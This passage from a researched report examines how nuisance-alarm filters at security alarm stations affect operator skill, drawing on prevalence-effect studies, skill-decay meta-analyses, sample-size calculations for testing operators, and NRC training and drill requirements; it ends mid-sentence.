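A doctor working without AI for a day sees the same kinds of images as the day before, just without the AI's marks. But when a filter fails in a storm, a security operator may face dozens of rain and foliage alarms, a kind they have not assessed for months.

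## Does clearing nuisance alarms by hand keep the skill alive?

Losing practice with rain and foliage alarms matters only if that practice taught operators something. One view is that operators should assess every alarm, because this makes someone accountable for each decision and keeps people alert when real intrusions are rare. An operator who has seen a thousand rain alarms should also know what rain looks like at that site. Speed and colleagues at Sandia argue instead that constant harmless alarms teach operators to dismiss all alarms, including real ones.

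### One target in a thousand

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false calls. This suggests that people want more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner.

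To test how strong the effect is, Speed and colleagues gave each participant 1,000 screens to search for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts. Each screen lasted up to seven seconds, and the session took about two and a half hours with two short breaks. One group had a T on half the screens, a second on a tenth, a third on a hundredth, and a fourth on just one screen. The final screen always contained a T.

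In the group with a single target, only one of 13 people found it. The results were preliminary, the participants were student interns, and searching for letters is very different from watching a fence. Speed and colleagues described the experiment as a proof of concept to justify a more realistic and more expensive one.

The other groups' results make the figure above harder to interpret. In *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, Speed, Woo and colleagues (2018) report that nobody in the group with targets on a tenth of the screens found the last T, and they could not explain why. About a third of the people in each of the two remaining groups found it. Even if we compare the figure above with the better of those two groups, where five of 14 succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six (by Fisher's exact test). People who had a target on half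 their screens still found only about half of the targets. The task was evidently hard however often targets appeared, and everyone was probably tired by the last screen.

A missed target doesn't necessarily mean that someone can't recognize it. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell targets from other things (*d′*) from the reluctance to report a target (*c*):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

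*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of targets that an operator reports, *F* is the share of harmless events that the operator wrongly reports as targets, and *z* converts a share into a distance in standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an operator reports 90% of intrusions and 10% of harmless events as targets. Then *d′* is about 2.6 and *c* is 0. If *c* rises to 1 and *d′* stays the same, the operator reports only 61% of intrusions and about 1% of harmless events. The operator can still tell a deer from a person as well as before, but is much less willing to answer "person".

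Sandia's participants were strongly biased toward answering "no target", even when half the screens contained a target. If nuisance alarms bias alarm station operators in the same way, the harm is a shift in their response criterion (*c*), which drills in recognizing intruders may not correct.

*Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with a simulated perimeter. Participants judged 1,000 alarms from birds, weather, animals and attackers, using video from five seconds before and after each alarm, a live view and a map. The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only 12 people from Sandia's general staff, and the attackers were too easy to spot. Participants' reluctance to report a threat still roughly followed the expected pattern, but this is weak support because the 12 people were spread over four conditions.

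### Would a filter cure the habit?

If rarity makes operators dismiss alarms, removing harmless alarms should help by making real intrusions a larger share of the rest, but they would still be very rare. Suppose the illustrative site with 60 alarms a day has one real intrusion in ten years. Without a filter, that is one alarm in about 219,000, close to the share of bags with guns that Speed and colleagues give for US airport screening in 2018 (0.0005%). A filter that passes 5% of the harmless alarms raises the share to about one in 11,000, which is 20 times higher but still far lower than in Sandia's hardest condition.

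The bias could also go the other way. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes a study of simulated baggage searches in which people made more false calls when 98% of the bags contained a target. An operator who believes that the filter passes only people might start to mistake animals for people, at least until a few months of fox alarms have corrected that belief. According to Cox, people who get feedback tend to miss rare targets, while people without it tend to make more false calls. Alarm station operators seldom learn whether they were right, so the prevalence effect may describe them less well than it describes people in a laboratory.

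Operators can also check an alarm on video before they dismiss it. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how much a chance to check matters. Students in a simulated chemical plant had to respond to quality alarms while doing another task. When only 10% of alarms were correct and the students could not check them, they acted on about 16% of them by the second half of the experiment.

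Another group of students could check each alarm against an image, which took about eight seconds. They checked nearly every alarm, even when nine out of ten were wrong. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds made little difference. But when the researchers added a third task, students more often acted on alarms without checking them.

This is good evidence that people don't automatically ignore an unreliable alarm. However, the students could always find the right answer in the image, whereas an operator has to judge what the video shows. One correct alarm in ten is also a far higher rate than an alarm station would have. Operators may well keep opening the video for years while gradually paying less attention to it.

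### When alarms have to wait

Even a careful operator can assess only one alarm at a time. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, a study from Sandia and Cornell University, treat alarms as a queue. If each takes 45 seconds to assess, an operator can get through at most 1,920 a day. Delays appear well below that limit, because alarms arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. For one operator, their formula reduces to

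average wait = ½ (1 + *C*²) × *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *S* is the time needed for each alarm, *ρ* is the share of the day that the operator spends on alarms, and *C* is the standard deviation of the assessment time divided by its average. The table uses the researchers' values of 46 seconds for *S*, including one second to switch tasks, and 0.1 for *C*.

| Alarms per day | Share of time spent on alarms | Average wait before assessment |
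|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | Under 1 second |
| 960 | 51% | 24 seconds |
| 1,700 | 91% | Nearly 4 minutes |

Bandlow and colleagues also assume that operators respond more slowly when they stop trusting the alarms, so they add 10 seconds to each alarm above 960 a day and 20 seconds above 1,920. At 1,700 a day, the extra 10 seconds would bring the work to more than 26 hours every 24 hours, and the queue would never clear. At their 272-sensor example site, one or two operators became overwhelmed as nuisance alarms increased, while three or more coped.

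The researchers had no data on real operators, so they chose the assessment times and delays for illustration. The model also assumes that alarms arrive independently at a steady average rate, which is least realistic in bad weather. In Russell's example, a light shower causes about 100 nuisance alarms, which would take one operator 75 minutes to clear. An operator who took them in order would need more than half an hour to reach an intruder's alarm in the middle of the list.

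The queue is therefore a strong reason to relieve operators during a storm, but it hardly justifies removing alarms on a calm night with 30 of them. Operators can also manage the queue without discarding alarms. Speed's KEEP and DEFER design would put urgent alarms first and leave the rest for someone to assess later, and that person would still get the practice.

### What does a nuisance alarm teach?

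Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition is often right. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has stored in memory. An experienced nurse who senses that a newborn has an infection before a blood test shows it is picking up real signs, even if she can't say what they are.

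According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop this skill only where cues reliably indicate what is happening, and only through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. In research on learning to read medical images, the mix of examples also affected what people learned.

| What learners need | What nuisance alarms supply |
|---|---|
| Reliable cues | Mostly good: weather, animals and foliage tend to leave different traces |
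| Long practice | Plenty, if every alarm reaches the console |
| Quick, clear feedback | Good when the video shows the cause, otherwise almost none |
| Varied examples | A wide range of harmless events, but no intrusions |

When operators practice on nuisance alarms, the weakest point is the feedback. An operator who sees a deer on camera knows the cause immediately. But when the picture is empty, the operator writes "wind" and nothing happens, which looks like confirmation even though nothing would have happened after almost any answer. On the illustrative site, an operator who called every alarm harmless without looking would be right more than 99.999% of the time.

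Kahneman and Klein discuss "wicked" environments, psychologist Robin Hogarth's term for those in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true. An operator who blames wind for a failing sensor's alarms also seems to be right for years. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in these conditions.

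*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* describes an experiment in which novices judged 200 different X-rays and got feedback on each. After a mistake, they saw the same image again, with arrows marking any fracture. An alarm log provides no comparable feedback, so operators may learn much less from a year of clearing alarms than one would expect from the number they clear.

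### Learning what normal looks like

Nuisance alarms do offer a huge supply of ordinary events, which have some value for training. Expert radiologists seem to find problems by noticing how an image differs from their mental picture of a normal one, according to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*. A breast radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* complained that academic training rarely covers reading normal cases, even though fewer than one in 100 screened women has cancer.

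*Chest X-ray evaluation training* (van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2019) tested how the share of normal examples affects learning. In the study, 103 medical students practiced on 20 chest X-rays with feedback. The share of normal X-rays was 30% for some students and 70% for others. All the students then took the same test, in which 60% of the X-rays were normal.

| Normal X-rays in practice | Abnormal X-rays recognized | Normal X-rays recognized |
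|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 56% |
| 70% | 89% | 70% |

The percentages combine students who watched a video lecture before practicing with those who watched it afterwards. Students who had practiced on more normal X-rays raised fewer false concerns but missed more disease, and they named the right disease about as often as the other group. The mix of normal and abnormal X-rays therefore seems to have affected mainly how readily students called an X-ray abnormal, as the rarity of targets did in the search experiments.

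These results support both sides of the argument. Seeing many harmless events helps people avoid reacting to them, but it also makes people more likely to miss harmful ones. However, the students practiced for less than half an hour, and a site's operators might in time learn enough about its normal patterns to improve at both.

Practicing mainly on abnormal images may instead weaken the ability to recognize normal ones. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists' sensitivity rose by 11.4% after a training set with immediate feedback, while their specificity, the share of normal cases they correctly judged normal, fell by 18.5%. The before and after scores came from different sets of mammograms, so the training may not explain all of the change. *What works in radiology education for medical students*, a review, suggests showing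 students normal and diseased images side by side. Nuisance alarms can provide only the normal examples.

### The alarms that a filter leaves

An upstream filter gives operators a biased sample of what happens at the fence. It passes events that match its model of an intrusion, such as a person walking toward the site or an animal that moves like one, so operators see these repeatedly. They least often see events that fit no familiar pattern, which are the main reason for keeping a human in the job.

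In 2018, Speed and colleagues thought there were too many possible ways to enter a site for the algorithms of the time to recognize attempts to hide an intrusion. Classifiers have improved since then, but a more lasting problem is that, according to Kahneman and Klein, an algorithm needs a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. An unusual intrusion has few similar cases. Kahneman and Klein also consider the ability to notice that a situation fits no known category to be a mark of real expertise. People can do this only if they know the usual categories well, and a filter hides most of the everyday events operators would learn them from.

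How serious the selection problem is depends on the design:

| Design | Ordinary rain alarm | Event the software is unsure about | Unusual intrusion wrongly classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream filter | Hidden | Hidden unless it meets the threshold for an alarm | Hidden |
| Three-way split | Logged but not displayed | Shown with the software's best guess | Hidden if the software is confident |
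| Sorting display | Shown with a label | Shown with a label | Shown with the wrong label |

Even the three-way split that Galiardi and colleagues proposed hides an unusual event if the software misclassifies it with high confidence. A sorting display keeps the event visible, but the operator has to recognize it despite the wrong label.

Operators also get a misleading view of the filter, because they see every nuisance alarm it wrongly passes, such as one set off by a fox, but none of the intrusions it wrongly suppresses. After a year of clearing nuisance alarms, an operator could reasonably conclude that the filter errs only on the side of caution.

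The remaining alarms, such as one caused by a fox that moves like a crawling person, may still give operators good practice at telling similar things apart, especially if someone tells them afterwards what caused each one.

### What operators lose with the nuisance alarms

Operators who no longer see nuisance alarms probably lose some of their knowledge of the site, such as which camera blurs in sleet, which sensor reacts to gusts, and how scattered weather alarms differ from alarms that follow a path. The X-ray results suggest that these operators would make more false calls when the filter fails. In a storm, they could send officers to one empty stretch of fence after another, leaving fewer available for a real intruder.

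Operators who stop clearing nuisance alarms lose much less of their ability to recognize an intruder than of their ability to recognize a nuisance alarm, because clearing those alarms never gave them practice with intruders. An operator who has cleared 50,000 rain alarms may have had no practice with intrusions except in planned tests whose cause was known in advance. Keeping nuisance alarms on the console would not provide that practice, but staged events might.

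The effect on alertness is uncertain. Slides by Speed and colleagues give some support to the people they disagree with. One shows the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform best at moderate arousal. It places people who work with autonomous systems near the sleepy end of the curve, then near the anxious end when the automation breaks down. The slide is an illustration rather than a measurement. But Speed and colleagues also point out that operators who see alarms only for actual attacks may never see one, which would make it hard to stay ready.

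## How quickly would alarm operators lose the skill, and how could a site measure it?

No published study seems to have tested alarm station operators before and after months without practice, so estimates of how fast they would lose the skill have to come from studies of other tasks. A site that wants to know about its own operators will have to test them.

Air traffic control is probably the closest job in which people have been tested before and after a break, since controllers also watch a screen and work out what is happening. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) describes five military controllers who handled busy simulated traffic before and after a break of two to four months and showed no clear change. But five people are too few for a statistical test, and four of them took extra training after the first session.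 Two had not handled such traffic for 18 months before the study began, so their skills may already have declined somewhat by the first session.

### Half the gain in six months

Much more evidence exists for skills that involve movement, such as flying, surgery and sports. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. Each result compares people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a break. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

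Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation with a nearly identical set of results, gives the equation for accuracy:

loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months without regular practice

Training had improved accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. The equation predicts that half of that gain, about 0.75, is lost after a little over six months. A third of this loss, 0.25, is predicted at the very start of the break. People may forget fastest in the first few days, which a straight line can't show.

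Suppose that training raises the share of staged intrusions an operator recognizes from 50% to 90%. Losing half the gain would leave the operator at 70%, missing three intrusions in ten instead of one. (Halving the gain in standard deviations instead of percentage points would leave 74%.)

The straight line can't be right for very long breaks, because it implies that people would lose everything they had learned after about 16 months and be worse than beginners after two years. *Retention of Critical Procedural Skills After Simulation Training* (Legoux, Gerein and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that tested people on critical procedures a year or more after simulation training. In all four studies that compared these results with performance before training, people still did better than they had before.

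Tatel's accuracy results also varied widely around the average, and the length of the break explained only 14% of that variation. Long breaks, which matter most to a site, are rare in the data. Of 493 retention intervals, 44% were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months.

### What earlier meta-analyses found

Winfred Arthur and three colleagues published the best-known earlier meta-analysis in 1998, covering 189 results from 53 articles on mental and physical tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010 dissertation that Wang and colleagues published as a book chapter in 2013, covered 111 results from research relevant to workplace training. Tatel reports skill losses from both by length of break, which allows a rough comparison.

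| Meta-analysis | First week | Three to six months | A year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur's, 1998 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Wang's, 2013 | Not comparable | 0.71 | No data |
| Tatel, accuracy only | About 0.27 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 1.18 at one year |

The losses are in standard deviations, and Tatel's are predicted from the equation. Tatel's text gives Arthur's figure for a year or more as 1.40, not the 1.27 in the accompanying table. The 1998 figure for a year or more comes from only three results, so its apparent improvement over the previous column means little.

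The analyses differ most on the first week. Tatel repeated the 1998 calculation using only skills that involve movement and found a first-week loss in accuracy of 0.13. The 1998 analysis included tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables, which people may forget almost at once.

Wang's analysis found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time. People lost the most skill on tasks with moderate mental and minimal physical demands, and the least on physically demanding tasks that needed little thought. Alarm assessment is closer to the first kind, since an operator barely moves and spends most of the effort interpreting video and sensor data. This is a reason to expect faster decay than the 2025 average.

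### Why operators may not match the average

Tatel counted a skill only if using it required movement. This excluded visual search, one of the closest laboratory tasks to scanning a video for an intruder, so the 6.5-month figure applies more to operating a camera than to judging what it shows.

Experienced operators should lose the skill more slowly than the people studied, since many of the studies trained people for only hours or days. Accuracy also fell more slowly on real-world tasks, by about 0.05 standard deviations a month compared with 0.16 on laboratory tasks. Complex tasks held up somewhat better than simple ones.

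People seem to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, but part of that difference may come from how retention is tested. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier experiment in which people who had learned a complex command-and-control simulation lost only 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks. But the paper points out that a complex task needs a long test, which gives people time to get used to the task again before the test ends.

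Much of the research has the same problem. The students in Bochum who had no refresher caught up with the others by their third attempt at starting the plant, so an average over several attempts would have hidden much of what they had forgotten. Tatel used only the first attempt where possible, but many researchers had not reported it separately. In 122 of Tatel's results, people did better after a break of more than a week than they had at the end of training. Relearning during the test could explain some of these results, as could working more slowly to avoid mistakes.

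*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) examined problems in measuring skill loss through an experiment with 150 people and a one-month break. The four tasks were two air traffic control simulations and two versions of a search task that tested perception and memory. Different ways of measuring and analyzing performance produced biased conclusions about decay, especially when people were relearning. For alarm assessment, an operator's first attempt after a break matters more than the average across attempts.

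Operators behind a filter also keep some practice. On the illustrative site, each would still see up to 270 alarms a year. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by only about 0.02 standard deviations a month when people had occasional chances to perform the task, compared with 0.08 when they had none. That looks like strong evidence for a little practice, but the equation for people with occasional practice also starts from a much larger loss:

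- without practice: loss = 0.21 + 0.08 × months
- with occasional practice: loss = 0.80 + 0.02 × months

According to these figures, people with some practice do worse for almost ten months. Practice is unlikely to have harmed them, so the two sets of studies probably differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used. Those differences may also explain the slower decline.

### A range for operators

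The table lists some of the fastest and slowest rates of skill loss that could apply to operators. The figures for laboratory and real-world tasks come from Tatel's separate equations for each, assuming that training improved accuracy equally in both.

| Evidence | How fast people lost the skill |
|---|---|
| 200 soldiers after basic training | Scores 18% to 26% lower after six weeks |
| Laboratory tasks, accuracy | Half the gain in about 4 months |
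| All movement skills, accuracy | Half the gain in about 6.5 months |
| Real-world tasks, accuracy | Half the gain in about 8 months |
| All movement skills, speed | Half the gain in about 13 months |
| Steering to follow a moving target | Little loss until after 14 months |

The results for the soldiers and the steering task come from Gawron's review. If the soldiers had kept losing skill at the same rate, their scores would have halved in about three or four months. In Legoux and colleagues' review, average scores had also fallen significantly by three months in all four studies that tested people then.

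A reasonable guess is that operators who get no practice at some part of alarm assessment would lose half the skill they gained in training after three months to a little over a year. The range is wide because none of the tasks it is based on closely resembles alarm assessment. The estimate is for people who learned the skill in a course, so an operator with ten years at the console could take much longer to lose that much.

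Gawron cites an earlier review that found performance at the end of training to be the main predictor of how much skill people retain. In a 1968 experiment with simulated space missions, people who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as those who had trained for 120. An operator who barely passed the course would therefore lose the skill at a rate near the fast end of the range.

A single operator could also lose different parts of the job at very different rates. The placements below are judgments based on how much practice the operator still gets and the type of task.

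| Part of the job | Practice left behind a filter | Likely speed of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a camera, calling up playback | On every alarm the filter passes | Slower than the range |
| Telling animals from people | Some, mostly with animals | Slow end |
| Recognizing rain, foliage and failing sensors | Almost none | Middle or fast end |
| Judging whether several alarms form a path | Almost none | Middle or fast end |
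| Switching to a backup system from memory | None outside drills | Fast end |

Operators get almost no practice at recognizing actual intruders, with or without a filter. This part of the skill starts to fade when their last training on staged intrusions ends, regardless of when the site installed the filter. If operators recognize fewer intruders a year after installation, the site could blame the software for a decline that would have happened anyway.

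### Hits and false calls

To separate lost skill from greater caution, an unaided test has to measure both the hit rate (the share of intrusions operators report) and the false-call rate (the share of harmless events they report as intrusions). Sensitivity, or *d′*, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-call rate).

Suppose an operator starts with 90% hits and 10% false calls. The table shows three ways the results could change.

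| Result | Hit rate | False-call rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Misses more intrusions | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Reports fewer events of either kind | 70% | 2% | 2.58 |
| Mistakes more harmless events for intrusions | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |

An operator with 70% hits and 2% false calls has only become more cautious about reporting an intrusion, and may just need to hear that the site prefers extra false calls to missed intrusions.

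An operator whose hits stay at 90% while false calls rise from 10% to 30% has lost as much sensitivity as one whose hits fall from 90% to 70% while false calls stay at 10%. A site that counted only hits would miss the first loss. Steady hits with more false calls may well be the most common result of a filter, since the filter removes practice with harmless events.

The calculation fails if an operator identifies every intrusion correctly, because *z* of 100% is infinite. Testers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false calls and 1 to the total. The formula also assumes that intrusions and harmless events vary equally in how threatening they look. Testers can check this by asking operators how sure they are of each answer.

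### How many intrusions does a test need?

A short test measures one operator's skill very imprecisely. An operator who recognizes 18 of 20 intrusions scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The same operator could score 70% on the next test without having lost any skill.

To compare two tests, a site can calculate the number of intrusions it needs in each:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

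*p₁* and *p₂* are the hit rates before and after, and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of mistaking chance variation for a change, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. The formula assumes the answers are independent.

| Fall in hit rate | Intrusions needed in each test |
|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 32 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
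| 90% to 85% | 686 |

To detect the loss of half the training gain in the earlier example, a site therefore needs 62 test intrusions before it installs the filter and 62 afterwards. Each test also needs harmless events. If half the events are harmless and each event takes 45 seconds, the time Bandlow and colleagues assumed in their model of alarm queues, each test lasts about an hour and a half.

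Operators who notice that half the events in a test are intrusions will probably become more willing to report one. If one event in ten is an intrusion, the test needs 620 events and takes nearly eight hours. Even one in ten is far above the real rate, which no practical test could reproduce. A site should use the same mix in every test so that a change in the mix isn't mistaken for a change in the operators.

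Few sites could spare each operator for eight hours, so most would have to pool results across operators. If 13 operators each assessed 50 events, including five intrusions, the site would have 65 intrusion assessments, and each operator would spend less than 40 minutes on the test. The pooled result would show whether the group had declined, but not which operators had. It should include only people who took both tests, so that new recruits don't distort the average.

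Pooling results across operators requires more intrusions, because one operator's answers tend to resemble each other. A standard correction multiplies the number of intrusions needed by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number each operator sees and *ρ* is the correlation between one operator's answers. With five intrusions each and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 62 to 87, which would take about 18 operators. Comparing operators with their own earlier scores may offset part of this increase. A site with only eight or ten operators would need to combine its results with those of other sites that use a similar filter.

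### Keeping the test from becoming practice

Short tests spread over many operators also reduce relearning during the test, because someone who assesses 50 events has much less opportunity to recover the skill than someone who assesses 620 in a day. Withholding the answers until the end should help too. The testers can then compare results on the first few events with results on later ones. A clear improvement would suggest that the overall score understates how much operators had forgotten.

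Recorded events from the site's own cameras and sensors have an advantage over ordinary work because the site can choose events of the same difficulty for both tests. In the Polish colonoscopy study, nobody could rule out that the patients had changed between the two periods. The site shouldn't reuse the same recordings, because operators may remember them. Ten Hove and colleagues prepared four versions of their traffic scenario with different aircraft and equal complexity. A site could prepare two versions and give half the operators version A before the filter and version B afterwards, and the other half the reverse. Any remaining difference in difficulty would then largely cancel out.

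The instructions need to stay the same as well. Operators told to be quick may make more mistakes than operators told to be careful, and Tatel found signs that accuracy declined less when the instructions had stressed accuracy. The site should therefore set one time limit, tell operators how it will score them, and record both speed and accuracy.

If a site wants to test how its two alarm stations work together, it should probably do so before testing operators individually. Arthur and colleagues trained 81 students, in teams of three, to respond to a simulated oil rig explosion, and retested them after an average of 73 days. Teams that went straight into the team exercise lost the most skill. Teams whose members had first done the whole task alone lost less, presumably because they had relearned some of it. Team practice improved individual performance much less, so a team test is less likely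 to distort the individual scores that follow.

Repeated tests can also hide decay, since each one gives operators some practice. Tatel recommends testing different people at each interval. For example, a site could test one group three months after the filter arrives, another after six months and a third after a year. This measures the decline more accurately but needs about three times as many operators, which makes pooling between sites even more important. Operators at a similar site without a filter should take the same tests, because their skill at recognizing intruders may be declining too.

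The three-month test is the hardest to get right. At the average rate in Tatel's data, operators would have lost about a third of their training gain by then, and their hit rate would have fallen from 90% to about 77%. Detecting that fall takes roughly 130 intrusions in each test, twice as many as detecting a fall to 70%. A site that used only 20 and found no significant change would have learned almost nothing about whether its operators had lost skill. Waiting a year would make an average decline easier to detect, but by then operators could have spent months missing three intrusions in ten.

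## Which drills keep operators able to recognize an unusual intrusion?

Alarm station operators rarely see a real intruder, so they have to learn in training what one looks like. American nuclear plants hold regular drills in which people play the attackers, and the operators take part. But operators can practice responding to an attack in a drill without practicing how to recognize one.

### What US rules require

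The NRC requires every power reactor to follow a training plan that implements section VI of Appendix B to part 73 of its regulations. Under the appendix, as reproduced by FindLaw, alarm station operators need at least 40 hours of on-the-job training before they take on contingency duties (their part in responding to an attack). They must also score at least 80% on a written exam and demonstrate each required task in practice.

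After that, they requalify every year. Sites may complete a yearly requirement up to three months early or late, so an operator who requalifies early one year and late the next could go 18 months in between. That could be a long gap for tasks operators never practice, because they might lose half of what they gained in training within three months to a little over a year.

Everyone with contingency duties also has to take part in a tactical response drill each quarter and a force-on-force exercise each year. In a force-on-force exercise, mock adversaries attack the site using equipment that simulates gunfire. A tactical response drill may cover only part of the site's defense. After each drill or exercise, the participants discuss what went wrong. The scenarios have to vary the attackers' targets, equipment, strategies and tactics.

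None of these rules specifically requires testing whether an operator can tell a threatening alarm from a harmless one. The appendix lists 13 topics for on-the-job contingency training, such as tactical movement, fields of fire and communications. Alarm assessment is not among them, though "use of assigned equipment" might include the alarm console. A separate list of 100 topics does include assessing alarms, but it applies to other nuclear licensees, not power reactors.

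A plant may well test alarm assessment anyway, since its own plan sets out which tasks operators must demonstrate. Outsiders can't check, because plants have to keep their security plans confidential. The public guidance suggests that weapons and personal equipment get most of the attention. The NRC's *Training and Qualification of Security Personnel at Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2021) devotes more than 35 pages to them and about three to exams, demonstrations and requalification.

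Force-on-force exercises probably don't maintain operators' ability to recognize an unusual intrusion. Mock attackers and armed guards are moving around the site, so the operators presumably know that an exercise is under way and that the next fence alarm will likely be from an attacker. They practice following an attack and directing the response, which are important skills, but they don't have to decide whether an intruder or an animal set off the alarm.

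The NRC says its guide's training recommendations are similar to those in the International Atomic Energy Agency's Nuclear Security Series No. 13 (2011). The guide also says that many nuclear utilities regard the "systematic approach to training" as international best practice. Trainers who use this approach analyze the job first, then design the training around the tasks they identify. For an alarm station, that would be a good reason to add assessment drills, because determining the cause of each alarm was the first sub-goal in Sandia's analysis of the operator's job.

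### A proposal for fewer drills

The security rule that the NRC proposed in June would relax many of these requirements for power reactors.

| Requirement | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-job training before contingency duties | At least 40 hours | Length set by the site |
| Proof of knowledge and skill | Written exam and hands-on demonstration | Method set by the site |
| Requalification | Every year | Every year |
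| Tactical response drills for each person | Four a year | Two a year |
| Force-on-force exercises for each person | One a year | One every three years |
| Variety in scenarios | Different targets, equipment, strategies and tactics | Different targets |

An operator now takes part in 12 drills and three exercises over three years. The proposed rule would set the minimum at six events, because an exercise could replace one drill. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, lists January 12, 2027, as the final rule's expected publication date.

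In April, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to let companies lead force-on-force exercises starting in 2028, Frazin (2026) reports in *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements*. The NRC now leads these exercises itself. The exercises will also have less outside involvement. The NRC argues that plants' mature training programs have consistently kept their security forces skilled, and that full-scale exercises take more resources than any other part of the program. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the proposed changes would leave plants more vulnerable to attacks that could cause meltdowns.

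The proposal could help or harm alarm assessment. If the present drills hardly exercise the skill, holding fewer of them will do it little harm, and a plant could use some of the time it saves for drills that do exercise it. The plant could also replace the written exam with a test on recorded alarms, since the NRC would accept other ways of evaluating people. But the proposal wouldn't require either change, and it would drop the wording that makes plants vary the attackers' methods. People who always practice the same emergency in the same way may not recognize it when it looks different.

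### Emergencies that come as expected

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on three emergencies they knew from their regular training: a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. Each pilot faced each emergency both as training usually presented it and in a less predictable way.

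In one study, airline pilots responded appropriately and much like one another when emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Casner, Geven and Williams concluded that airline training gave pilots plenty of practice at responding to emergencies, but perhaps little at recognizing them and choosing a response. They recommended training that includes both.

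The experiment's two conditions resemble the unaided test and the sudden takeover described earlier. The pilots had the skill but used it less well when they didn't know what was coming. Surprise alone could explain part of the difference, so the result doesn't prove that the pilots had merely memorized a routine. Either way, a good score in a predictable drill is weak evidence of how an operator will perform on an ordinary night.

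Planned test alarms at an alarm station are predictable because operators who have been told about a test already know the cause. A drill that repeats a few familiar intrusions has the same weakness even when it is unannounced, because operators can learn to recognize the drill. They might then miss an intruder who does something the training staff has never acted out.

### Practice with variety

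In a later experiment, researchers tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots practiced handling engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a small propeller aircraft, which most of them did not normally fly. Ten knew which failure was coming and practiced the same few versions repeatedly. For the other ten, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing, and they learned what had failed only after their first attempt at handling it. Pilots in both groups flew for about half an hour.

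All the pilots then had to fly a circuit at an unfamiliar airport, where one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten who had practiced with variety landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had practiced predictably. That is a large difference for half an hour of practice, and it is unlikely to be due to chance even with such small groups.

During practice, however, the pilots in the varied group generally took longer to identify the failures. A security manager who judged drills by operators' performance during practice would therefore probably choose predictable ones.

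The two groups did about equally well in another surprise test, where the airspeed reading was wrong, a problem neither had practiced. Variety seems to have helped pilots apply what they had learned to a new combination of problems, without making them better at handling surprises in general. Operators may likewise need drills that show how the main things they have to tell apart, such as people, animals, weather and failing sensors, appear on the site's equipment. No site could stage every possible intrusion, but an operator who knows these patterns well is more likely to notice an event that fits none of the harmless ones.

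The researchers tested the pilots soon after practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted for months. They also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from varied examples and how much from the pilots not knowing what would happen.

### How often, and with what feedback?

Psychologists have found in many experiments that people remember material longer when they study it in several sessions spread over time than when they study it in one long session. Most of this research is about facts and word lists, but it is a reason to prefer four half-hour drills a year to one two-hour drill.

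Tatel's equation for the loss of accuracy gives a rough idea of the right interval. Suppose that every drill fully restores the skill. The share of the training gain that an operator has lost just before the next drill is then

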